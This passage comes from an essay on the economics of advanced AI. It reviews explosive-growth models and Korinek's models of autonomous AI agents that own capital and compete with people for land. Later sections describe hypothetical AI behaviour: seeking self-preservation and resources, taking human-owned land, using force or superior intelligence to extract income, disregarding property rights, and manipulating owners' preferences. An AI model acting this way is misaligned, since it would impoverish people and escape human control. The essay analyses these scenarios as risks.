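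The economy then divides effective compute between training AI systems, which determines what tasks they can do, and running them, which determines how many digital workers are available for those tasks. Companies can also make up for a smaller training run by letting a system compute for longer on each problem. In one example, running a system on 100 times as much computing power extends its abilities as far as a tenfold larger training run would. Beyond a certain point, only more training can automate harder tasks.

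The extra output funds more chips and research, which raise output again. Several things slow this feedback. The faster the economy builds chip factories and data centers, the more each one costs. Chips wear out quickly, energy supplies are limited, and waste heat limits how much computing the planet can support. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, and can assume either that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks or that they never work again.

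In the basic version of GATE, a benevolent social planner makes all the decisions, as in the business cycle model. The planner chooses how much to consume, how much to spend on chips, research and other capital, and how to divide computing between training AI systems and running them. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about competition between AI companies. The market for trained systems may well not be competitive, because they are expensive to create and cheap to copy.

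One optional setting makes the planner undervalue research, because companies cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The planner then chooses less research than would be best for the household, which is a wedge in the sense used earlier. But users set its size, and it represents markets' failure to reward research rather than a difference between AI's goals and people's. Another setting makes investors uncertain about how much computing full automation requires and lets them learn as the economy develops.

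*GATE* leaves out TFP growth from anything other than AI. If output rises in the model, AI investment is the cause, so the simulations do not test whether AI or something else drives growth.

### Why Jones and Tonetti expect a slow explosion

The most detailed opposing result comes from a March 2026 paper by Jones and Tonetti, which uses historical data to estimate how much weak links matter. In the task-based models, the tasks left to people limit output however good machines become at the rest. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

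They estimate that machines had taken over 33 percent of the tasks in US private business by 1950 and 81 percent by 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Automating more tasks raised spending on machines, but cheaper machines lowered spending on the tasks that were already automated, and the two effects nearly canceled. This explains how an economy can automate most of its work and still appear to be on a balanced growth path.

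The estimate that continued automation after 1950 accounts for 87 percent of TFP growth depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, the figure is 57 percent. With 0.5, the growth that would have been lost without that automation exceeds all the growth that occurred. If automation proceeded at half the speed that ChatGPT estimated, the average gap between the improvement of machines and that of people could be close to zero, instead of at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

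In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to build a growth model. New ideas improve machines a great deal and people a little, better machines automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They simulate one future in which machines keep improving as they have in private business, and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

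| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly productivity growth above people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

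Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which measures the total strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. With their values it is

Φ = (0.5 + 0.57 η)/3

η measures how strongly new ideas improve machines, and dividing by 3 reflects how fast ideas become harder to find. In the private business case, η is 4.13 and Φ is 0.95. In the computer case, η is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06. Growth explodes if Φ is above one, as in the computer case. If Φ is below one, long-run growth is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent, the private business case gives growth of 19 percent a year.

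So even Jones and Tonetti's slower case leads to very fast growth, at least when the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero. This takes more than a century because Φ is so close to one. The result is also sensitive to the measured speed of automation, which their approximate formula for Φ uses. Halving that speed would lower Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to about 1.3 percent.

They also vary whether machines can take over the last tasks. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at their own work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the private business case, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from data in the coming decades which path the economy was on.

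### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Much of this disagreement is about speed. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if capital's share of income is stable, growth from automation is approximately

x/(1−σ)

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity between tasks. With σ at 0.3, taking over 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of about 2.9 percent, and taking over 20 percent gives about 29 percent. Even if σ were zero, the strictest possible weak links, automation of 20 percent a year would still give growth of 20 percent. Weak links make each step of automation less valuable, but they do not cap growth while automation continues.

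Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once AI has automated the weak links. It also attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the elasticity rather than the speed of automation. But in the formula, raising the elasticity σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases growth by only 40 percent, while automating ten times as fast increases it tenfold. The more important objection is therefore that Jones and Tonetti base the future speed of automation on the past.

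*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives several reasons why the past may be a poor guide. In Jones and Tonetti's model, all research adds to one stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, but companies would have strong incentives to work on the tasks that hold them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers who could do people's remaining jobs. AI may also change how discovery works, for example by helping scientists combine old ideas, in which case estimates from the last 40 years would no longer apply.

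Trammell and Korinek add that people have a finite set of abilities. Once machines have all of them, machines can also do any new task that people could do, so inventing new jobs would no longer preserve a human weak link.

Others doubt that automation will spread so quickly outside computing. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are already growing explosively but argue that economic growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely. It would require companies to automate quickly across the whole economy, consumers to spend mainly on goods that machines can make, and AI to automate research. It would also require buyers for the output and little damage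 from AI-driven cyberattacks. They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

They recommend thinking about levels of income instead of growth rates. Over 15 years, an economy that doubles grows 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich grows 16.6 percent. This is a useful check on intuition, but the fact that an income level seems implausible is weak evidence against explosive growth, because people in 1700 would also have found today's incomes hard to believe.

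### The evidence that would settle it

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in their study of AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They examine whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or more training chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. This requires the combined strength of two feedback loops to exceed one. In the first, existing software makes further software improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, better software makes AI more capable of finding further improvements.

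Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a figure of about 9 percent since the first coding agents came out, and it has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but could be soon.

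The 9 percent is a rough calculation based on engineers' estimates of how much AI helps them. Even a figure above 15 percent would not guarantee a long explosion, because the loops can weaken as the easy tasks run out. Research might also run short of chips for experiments, high-quality data or human judgment about what to try. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how quickly their software becomes more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and how many technical advances come from AI. Outsiders know only part of this. They know, for example, that the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

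AI might also become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to improve AI narrow and the ability to do other work broad. An explosion in narrow abilities would appear in research benchmarks but might barely affect the output of hospitals or building firms. To find out whether weak links hold back the wider economy, economists would need to track how fast companies automate physical work.

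Energy and materials are another possible limit because, as Conversable Economist points out, AI will not create land or natural resources. The effect depends on whether other inputs can replace them. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and this share is not clearly rising. If it stays at 5 percent and machines do all the work, each point of growth in technology gives 20 points of growth in output, compared with 1.5 points when capital's share is a third. In that case, limited resources barely slow the economy.

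The conclusion changes if resources are a weak link. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. If energy use grew with output at 30 percent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 32 years, or in about 89 years at 10 percent. That would allow a few decades of explosive growth, but the need to build power plants, transmission lines and chip factories could hold the economy back much sooner. A sustained rise in the share of income going to energy and land would be evidence that resources were limiting growth.

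So far, the wider economy shows few signs of an explosion. Trammell and Korinek report that growth is not rising, that capital and labor still complement each other, and that computers' share of the capital stock is not rising rapidly. This counts against an explosion led by robots and factories, which should appear gradually in the data. It is little evidence against one led by software research, because the models predict that such an explosion would change the rest of the economy late and suddenly.

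Governments could also prevent explosive growth even if it were technically possible. Erdil and Besiroglu regard regulation as one of the more serious objections, although they think lasting restrictions would require worldwide coordination. After reviewing nine counterarguments, they estimate about even odds that widespread automation will happen and lead to explosive growth this century.

### What the models replace

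Explosive growth models drop the features of standard models that would keep growth steady. Output pays for research, so technology no longer comes from outside the economy. Output also pays for digital workers, so the number of people no longer limits the workforce. If this feedback from output to technology and labor is strong enough, the models also have no balanced growth path.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, made an early version of this change by treating AI as the latest stage of automation that has been under way for at least 200 years. They asked whether automating research could produce a singularity. Most later work still uses the same parts as ordinary growth theory: a production function, an ideas production function and a rule for investment. In the Anthropic Institute's model, research has only a small effect by 2030. That model uses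 the same kind of ideas production function but leaves out some of the feedback from research to automation.

### What they keep

The assumptions about saving vary from model to model, but most are simple:

| Model | How the economy saves and invests | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | A fixed share of output goes into machines and digital workers | Nobody |
| Trammell and Korinek | Usually a fixed share, with an Euler equation as a check | Nobody, or a household |
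| Davidson and colleagues | The condition for an explosion follows if computing and research receive fixed shares of output | Nobody |
| Jones and Tonetti | 20 percent of output goes into capital and a fixed share into research | Nobody |
| *GATE* | The best plan for present and future consumption | A social planner |

A fixed saving rate is convenient, but it can be far from what a household would choose. The economy in which one machine builds one copy of itself a year grows 15 percent a year if it saves 20 percent of output. A household with a discount rate ρ of 1 percent and a θ of 2 would earn a return of 95 percent after depreciation. By the Ramsey rule, its consumption would grow 47 percent a year, and it would save 52 percent of output. Fast growth makes households save less in ordinary models, where technology raises their income, but here the income comes from the machines they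 buy.

Trammell and Korinek use the same reasoning to show that impatience can't stop an explosion. Under the rule, the consumption growth a household wants is proportional to the return on capital, so if the return keeps rising, desired growth must too. This can be avoided only if θ rises fast enough as people become richer that a household with plenty hardly wants any more. Nobody knows whether people would behave this way at a hundred times today's income.

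These models also mostly keep a single good that serves as food, robots, chips and haircuts. Jones and Tonetti even produce new ideas from it. Trammell and Korinek show that this assumption hides how much faster machines can grow than consumption. Suppose machines can build machines without people, but consumer services still need workers, and capital contributes a third of the output of those services. If the stock of machines grows 15 percent a year, consumption grows only 5 percent, and workers still receive two-thirds of the income from those services.

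Markets in these models usually remain competitive as well. A lack of buyers is never a problem, because everything the economy produces is either consumed or invested.

Some older growth models let companies decide whether to invest in research, which makes explosive growth less certain. In the Schumpeterian models that Trammell and Korinek review, a company pays for a discovery because it can profit until a competitor overtakes it. If AI makes discoveries come faster, each company has less time to earn back its costs and may decline to fund research, even if computers can do it. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which automating part of research lowers growth because companies invest less in the other part.

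### An explosion without an AI decision-maker

None of the models in the table needs AI to decide anything. The digital workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's model accumulate because a fixed parameter sets how much the economy invests in them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI is a machine that becomes more productive at more tasks. In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI can do all software research, but its effect enters the condition as a share of the work, f_S, regardless of who chooses the research projects. Output can become infinite even if AI makes no decisions.

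GATE is the clearest example because it describes AI in the most detail but still leaves every decision to a planner who shares the household's goals. As in the business cycle model, a perfectly loyal AI could replace the planner without changing the results. The models therefore help estimate how fast an economy could grow if AI did the work, but reveal very little about what would happen if AI decided what work to do.

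The choice of decision-maker could nevertheless matter far more in a fast-growing economy than in an ordinary one. In the earlier example of an AI fund that was more patient than its owner, extra saving raised output by 22 percent but no further. When machines can replace all workers, extra saving raises the growth rate. Suppose the return on capital is 20 percent and θ is 2. An owner with a discount rate of 4 percent would choose growth of 8 percent a year, while a fund that acted as if the rate were 1 percent would choose 9.5 percent. After 50 years, the economy would produce about twice as much under the fund's choice as under the owner's, but the owner would have consumed less than planned for decades.

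## AI systems with goals, income and property of their own

In models of explosive growth, machines may produce everything, but people still receive the output. An independent AI agent would receive some of that output itself, because it would earn income, hold property and spend money on its own ends. Standard models have no such agent. The economist Anton Korinek presented a model that includes one in slides for talks in 2018 and 2019, and later work has taken up parts of it.

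### People and machines as two populations

Economics usually treats spending on people as consumption, explained by their preferences, and spending on machines as investment, explained by technology. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both people and machines as groups that supply inputs to production, use up part of the output, and grow or shrink in number. Korinek's term for the output a group uses up is "absorption", which covers both food for people and electricity for machines.

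In slightly simplified notation, the general version in Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, has three equations:

Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

X_h + X_m = Y

N_i(t+1) = G_i(x_i) N_i(t)

The letter h stands for humans, m for machines and i for either group. In the production equation, L is the labor a group supplies, A is its productivity, and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In the absorption equation, the two groups together use up all output. In the last equation, which describes population, N is the number of people or machines, x is absorption per member, and G is a growth function. If G is 1.05, the group grows by 5 percent a year. The value of x at which G equals 1 is the group's subsistence level, which for a machine is the cost of power, repairs and eventual replacement.

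Korinek treats maximizing utility and maximizing G as equivalent descriptions of a group's behavior. The model therefore requires only that machines use resources to maintain and multiply themselves, not that they have feelings or consciousness.

Several familiar models are special cases of the model in Korinek (2019), *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*. It becomes the core growth model if the number of people is fixed at one representative household and machines follow the usual equation for capital. Another case describes people and horses, which depended on each other for centuries until tractors made horses useless on farms.

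### When one group reinvests more

In a hypothetical economy where machines do all the work, capital earns 20 percent a year after depreciation. People own capital that initially earns 95 units of income a year, and AI agents own capital that earns 5. People reinvest 10 percent of their income, so it grows 2 percent a year. The AI agents reinvest 90 percent, so theirs grows 18 percent.

| Year | Total output | Absorbed by people | Absorbed by AI agents | AI share | Growth of output |
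|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 142 | 116 | 26 | 18% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 278 | 141 | 137 | 49% | 9.9% |
| 30 | 889 | 172 | 717 | 81% | 14.9% |

Nobody takes anything from people in this example. Their income rises by 81 percent in 30 years, and they consume nine-tenths of it throughout. An economist who looked only at total output would wrongly conclude that people had become almost nine times as rich.

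### Competing for land and energy

A falling share can become a falling standard of living when both groups need something that nobody can make more of. Korinek's main example is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Machines can replace people completely, and the fixed resource earns the share α of all income. For illustration, suppose α is one-half and the economy has 100 units of the fixed resource, land, and 100 people who each supply one unit of labor. A machine does the work of four people and takes one unit of output a year to maintain. The number of people also adjusts in Korinek's version, but the table holds it at 100 to make living standards easier to see. The table shows the number of machines the economy eventually settles at.

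| Who owns the land | Machines | Output | Absorbed by people | Absorbed by machines | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before machines exist | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| People | 75 | 200 | 125 | 75 | 0.25 |
| Half each | 218 | 311.5 | 93.9 | 217.6 | 0.16 |
| Machines | 400 | 412.5 | 12.1 | 400.4 | 0.12 |

When people own the land, they add machines until the last one produces just enough to cover its upkeep. Output doubles, and people as a group consume 25 percent more. Machines are not always worth having. The first one here adds 2 units of output and uses 1 for upkeep. If it did the work of only one and a half people, it would add 0.75 units, less than its upkeep, and people would be better off without it.

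When machines own the land, they spend the income from it on more machines, well past the point where this makes sense for people. The last machine adds about half a unit of output but uses up a whole unit. Output is twice as high as when people own the land, but people's absorption is 90 percent lower.

Korinek gives two readings of the case in which people own the land. Either people also own the machines, or the machines are "emancipated but broke" and earn only their own upkeep. The quantities are the same under both readings. In this model, whether an AI owns the scarce resource matters much more than whether it is legally free.

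People also fare differently from one another. The wage column shows that a person who owns no land earns half as much after the machines arrive, although people are richer on average.

Korinek finds that if machine productivity keeps rising, both the wage and the human population eventually fall to zero, with three exceptions. People can survive if AI never acquires property rights in the fixed resource, if it has no use for the resources that human consumption requires, or if it needs something that only human labor can provide. An AI economy that operated entirely in space might meet the second condition. The model does not determine whether any of these exceptions holds, which depends on law, engineering and human abilities.

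Economists often answer such worries with the theory of comparative advantage, under which a less productive country still gains from trading with a more productive one. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek replies that there can be gains from exchange, but there is no guarantee that a person can live on them. In the bottom row of the table, for example, people still have work, but each earns an eighth of what they consumed before machines existed.

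### Taxing an AI that owns everything

If AI owned all the capital, people could still live on tax revenue. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models an AI entity that owns the whole capital stock and spends part of output on its own goals. That spending doesn't benefit people and yields no tax. The government taxes the rest of output and gives the revenue to people, whose consumption equals it.

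Suppose an AI owns 100 units of capital that produce 125 units of output, including the capital that has not worn out. With a discount factor of 0.96, the AI spends 4 percent, or 5 units, on its own goals. A 4 percent tax on the remaining 120 gives people 4.8 units and leaves 115.2 units of capital for next year. After 20 years at the same rates, people receive 81 units a year. With no tax they would receive nothing, however fast the economy grew. With a 50 percent tax they would receive 60 units in the first year, but the capital stock would shrink to 60 and keep shrinking.

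Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these AI systems to harvesting a growing tree. With logarithmic preferences, the best tax rate is one minus the human discount factor, or 4 percent if the factor is 0.96. This rate doesn't depend on the AI's productivity or goals, which is useful because nobody knows what those goals would be. But the result is specific to these preferences. If people were less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later, with an elasticity of 0.5 instead of one, the best rate in the same economy would be about 11 percent.

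The same equations can describe a few human owners who already consume all they want and reinvest the rest, so much of the problem could arise without an AI that has goals. The assumption that the AI will pay tax is harder to justify. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on the corporate income tax, which corporations pay today because a court can seize their assets.

### Labor, capital and decisions

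Korinek's model drops the assumption that only people consume. Critics of the economics of advanced AI also object to other assumptions, including those behind the terms "labor" and "capital". Capital usually means things that people own and that make no decisions. Labor means people, who can learn new jobs and whose number grows slowly. An AI agent can learn and make decisions, like labor, but a company can own it and produce more of it, like capital. Economists who classify AI as capital may assume, without noticing, that it never acts on its own.

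The distinction affects prices. A growing human workforce has not pushed wages steadily down, because more people also buy more and find more to do. Mass production usually makes a manufactured good cheaper. If both patterns held for AI agents, demand for them would grow with their number while the cost of each one fell, so there might be no price at which their number stopped growing. Supply can still equal demand every day while both keep rising, and growth theory routinely models such paths, so some critics are wrong to conclude that this market has no equilibrium. But their objection is fair against anyone who expects AI to settle at a stable price and quantity like an ordinary machine. In the land example, the number of machines stops growing only because land is scarce.

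Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, divide the inputs differently. Their production function is

Output = F(X, S)

X is hardware, meaning the muscles and machines that perform physical actions. S is software, meaning the human thought and computer programs that direct those actions. People and machines can replace each other within each category, but production needs both hardware and software. Replacing muscles with machines is mechanization, and replacing thought with programs is automation. The standard industrial model is the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. On this view, the Industrial Revolution offers little reassurance about AI, because it created thinking jobs for people whose physical work machines had taken over, and AI would take over the thinking.

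This split comes closer to separating decisions from the work of carrying them out than the split between capital and labor does. A truck counts as hardware (X), and the dispatcher who directs it counts mostly as software (S). Suppose the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the economy has 100 units of each, and output is 100. People supply 90 units of the software and programs supply 10. If the programs' supply grows a hundredfold, to 1,000 units, and nothing else changes, output rises to 183. It could never pass 200, however much software is added, because the amount of hardware is fixed. Hardware's share of income rises from 50 to 92 percent, and people's pay for thinking falls from 45 units to a little over one.

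The programs also earn little, about 14 of the 183 units. So as long as AI systems competed with each other, they would have to own hardware to become rich, even if they supplied almost all of an economy's instructions. The framework also shares a limitation with the task-based models: S measures how much instruction the economy has, regardless of whose purposes the instructions serve.

### Copies, and preferences that AI can change

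Models of markets usually assume that one can count the participants, which is difficult with software. A thousand copies of one AI might be a thousand competitors or a single firm, and competing copies could become a single firm by merging.

Copying also weakens the argument from comparative advantage. A consultant who types faster than any typist still hires a typist, because typing would take time away from consulting. A busy AI can start another copy instead. If a copy costs $2 an hour and does twice as much work per hour as a person, no employer needs to pay the person more than $1 an hour, whatever else the AI could be doing.

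Economists take people's preferences as given and judge outcomes by them, but an AI that understood people better than they understood themselves might change those preferences. For example, the AI fund that saved more than its owner wanted left the owner worse off. If the fund persuaded the owner to become equally patient, the wedge would disappear, and the same path would count as a gain. The welfare calculation would be the same whether the fund gave the owner good advice or manipulated them.

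Parents shape their children's preferences too, and some economists have modeled how. Those models may help describe the process, but someone still has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. For children, societies decide this partly through laws that restrict what adults may persuade them to do.

### How much of the standard predictions survives

Economists can reply that their main predictions hold despite these criticisms, and this seems right for forecasts of rapid growth and a collapsing labor share. In the land table, output rises as machines own more of the land, and labor's share of income falls from 12.5 percent when people own the land to about 3 percent when machines do. In the reinvestment example, AI ownership makes growth faster. But when some of the owners are AI systems, a model that forecasts growth and the labor share correctly can still be badly wrong about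 human consumption.

Another reply is that an AI's spending is usually investment for an owner. When a company's software orders more chips, the shareholders expect to profit, and standard models can represent the purchase. This describes today's economy well. Korinek sees large technology companies as a possible forerunner of independent agents, because they spend heavily on improving themselves while shareholders have limited control. But the comparison is loose, because people still own these companies' profits and can sell their shares.

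Adding AI agents need not hurt people either, because when people own the land, the machines make them richer whether or not the machines are free. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, also finds that an economy with several types of agents "fits easily into our frameworks". The algebra behind the table supports this, since it needed only a production function and a rule for each group's spending. Economists could therefore have included AI owners in their models of advanced AI, but most have chosen not to.

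### Whether AI spending counts as consumption

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts a household's purchases as consumption and a company's purchases of equipment as investment. It leaves out intermediate costs, such as the electricity a factory uses, because the price of the factory's products already covers them. If an independent AI bought electricity to keep running, the purchase could fit any of these categories.

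Measured GDP can depend heavily on how statisticians classify the machines' upkeep. When machines own the land, GDP is 412.5 if upkeep counts as consumption or investment, and 12.1 if it counts as an intermediate cost. If the machines' share of the land rises from nothing to half, machines absorb 142.6 more output and people absorb 31.1 less. GDP then rises by 111.5 on the first definition, even though people are poorer, and falls by 31.1 on the second.

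The narrower definition tracks human living standards, but using it requires a moral judgment. An accountant who regarded enslaved people as property would record their food as a cost, like animal feed. After emancipation the same meals would count as consumption, and GDP would rise although nobody ate more. Whether an AI's electricity is a cost or consumption likewise depends on whether the AI's welfare counts, which cannot be determined from the accounts. Korinek and Lockwood give the AI no weight in social welfare, and their optimal tax depends on that choice.

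Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) suggest in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that, for inequality among a country's people, it makes no difference whether part of the country's income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. Statisticians already distinguish what a country produces from what its residents earn, so they could treat AI systems that own capital as foreigners and report human income separately. In one of the paper's scenarios, people and AI accumulate capital side by side, and the AI-owned share approaches 100 percent. Growth accelerates, but people don't benefit from it. Inequality among people might even decline, so a government that tracked only GDP and the gap between rich and poor could miss that people were gaining nothing from the growth.

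Human and machine absorption are hard to separate in practice. Using US accounts for 2018, Korinek classified household consumption (68 percent of GDP) as human absorption and investment (18 percent) as machine absorption. Much investment goes into houses and factories that serve people later, so 18 percent is too high a figure for what machines use for themselves. Korinek warns of an error in the other direction, because companies record most AI spending as an intermediate cost.

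Price indexes are also a problem when AI agents are consumers. Trammell defines real consumption growth as the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. This index is reliable only if everyone has the same preferences and divides their spending in the same way at every income. AI agents and people probably wouldn't meet these conditions. Suppose 60 percent of spending is on chips for AI agents and 40 percent is on food and housing for people. If the quantity of chips grows 30 percent and the quantity of food and housing falls 5 percent, the index shows real consumption growing by 16 percent.

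Korinek concludes that each type of entity has its own growth rate. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business), he estimates that the AI part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human part had almost stagnated. These rates depend on how he divided the economy, and people own and use much of what he counts as AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a similar outcome, a "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity grows explosively and humans have very little control. It attributes this to companies deploying AI whose work nobody has checked.

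### What AI wants and who enforces ownership

Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists four stages of AI: calculator, advisor, delegated agent and autonomous actor. Korinek says economists have thought a lot about the first two and barely begun on the others. Adding an autonomous actor to a model is manageable. It requires a second type of agent with a budget, a spending rule and a share of the property, though it is difficult to choose numbers for these.

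The reinvestment example depends on one such number, the share of income that the AI agents reinvest. If they reinvested 10 percent, as people do, their share of output would stay at 5 percent forever. If they reinvested 90 percent, it would reach 81 percent in 30 years. Economists can estimate human saving from centuries of records, but there are no records of AI systems that own capital.

Korinek borrows an assumption from AI theory, where Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will seek self-preservation and more resources whatever its final goals, because both help it achieve them. If they are right, high reinvestment is the natural assumption. But the argument concerns hypothetical systems, and the preferences of current language models often shift with the prompt. The model does not require every AI to behave this way, however. Suppose agents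 with 4 of the 5 units of AI income reinvest 10 percent, and those with the remaining unit reinvest 90 percent. After 30 years, the second group receives 44 percent of all output.

The other missing input is ownership, because a standard model assumes that everyone keeps what they own unless they sell it. In the land example, trade with machines raises people's absorption from 100 to 125, so people prefer trading to isolation. The machines absorb 75 units if people own the land and 400 if the machines own it. They also gain from trade, but they would gain far more by taking the land. Economists can calculate that incentive, but whether the machines could act on it depends on weapons, police and control of computer systems.

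An AI might respect human property because the same laws protect its own. But a group can apply rules reliably among its members while denying their protection to outsiders, as colonial governments often did. Korinek's slides mention brute force and the use of superior intelligence to extract income as ways to gain resources outside the market. Growiec and colleagues consider a capable AI that disregards human property. It would then set human incomes, possibly at zero. Their analysis of taxes and transfers assumes that people avoid this outcome.

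One of Korinek's policy options is to reserve certain property rights for humans. In the land example, this would keep the economy in the row where people absorb 125 units. But a person's ownership of land consists largely of an entry in a registry, which officials maintain, judges interpret and police enforce. If AI systems took over those jobs, the division of property would depend partly on their decisions, and none of these models has an equation for those decisions.
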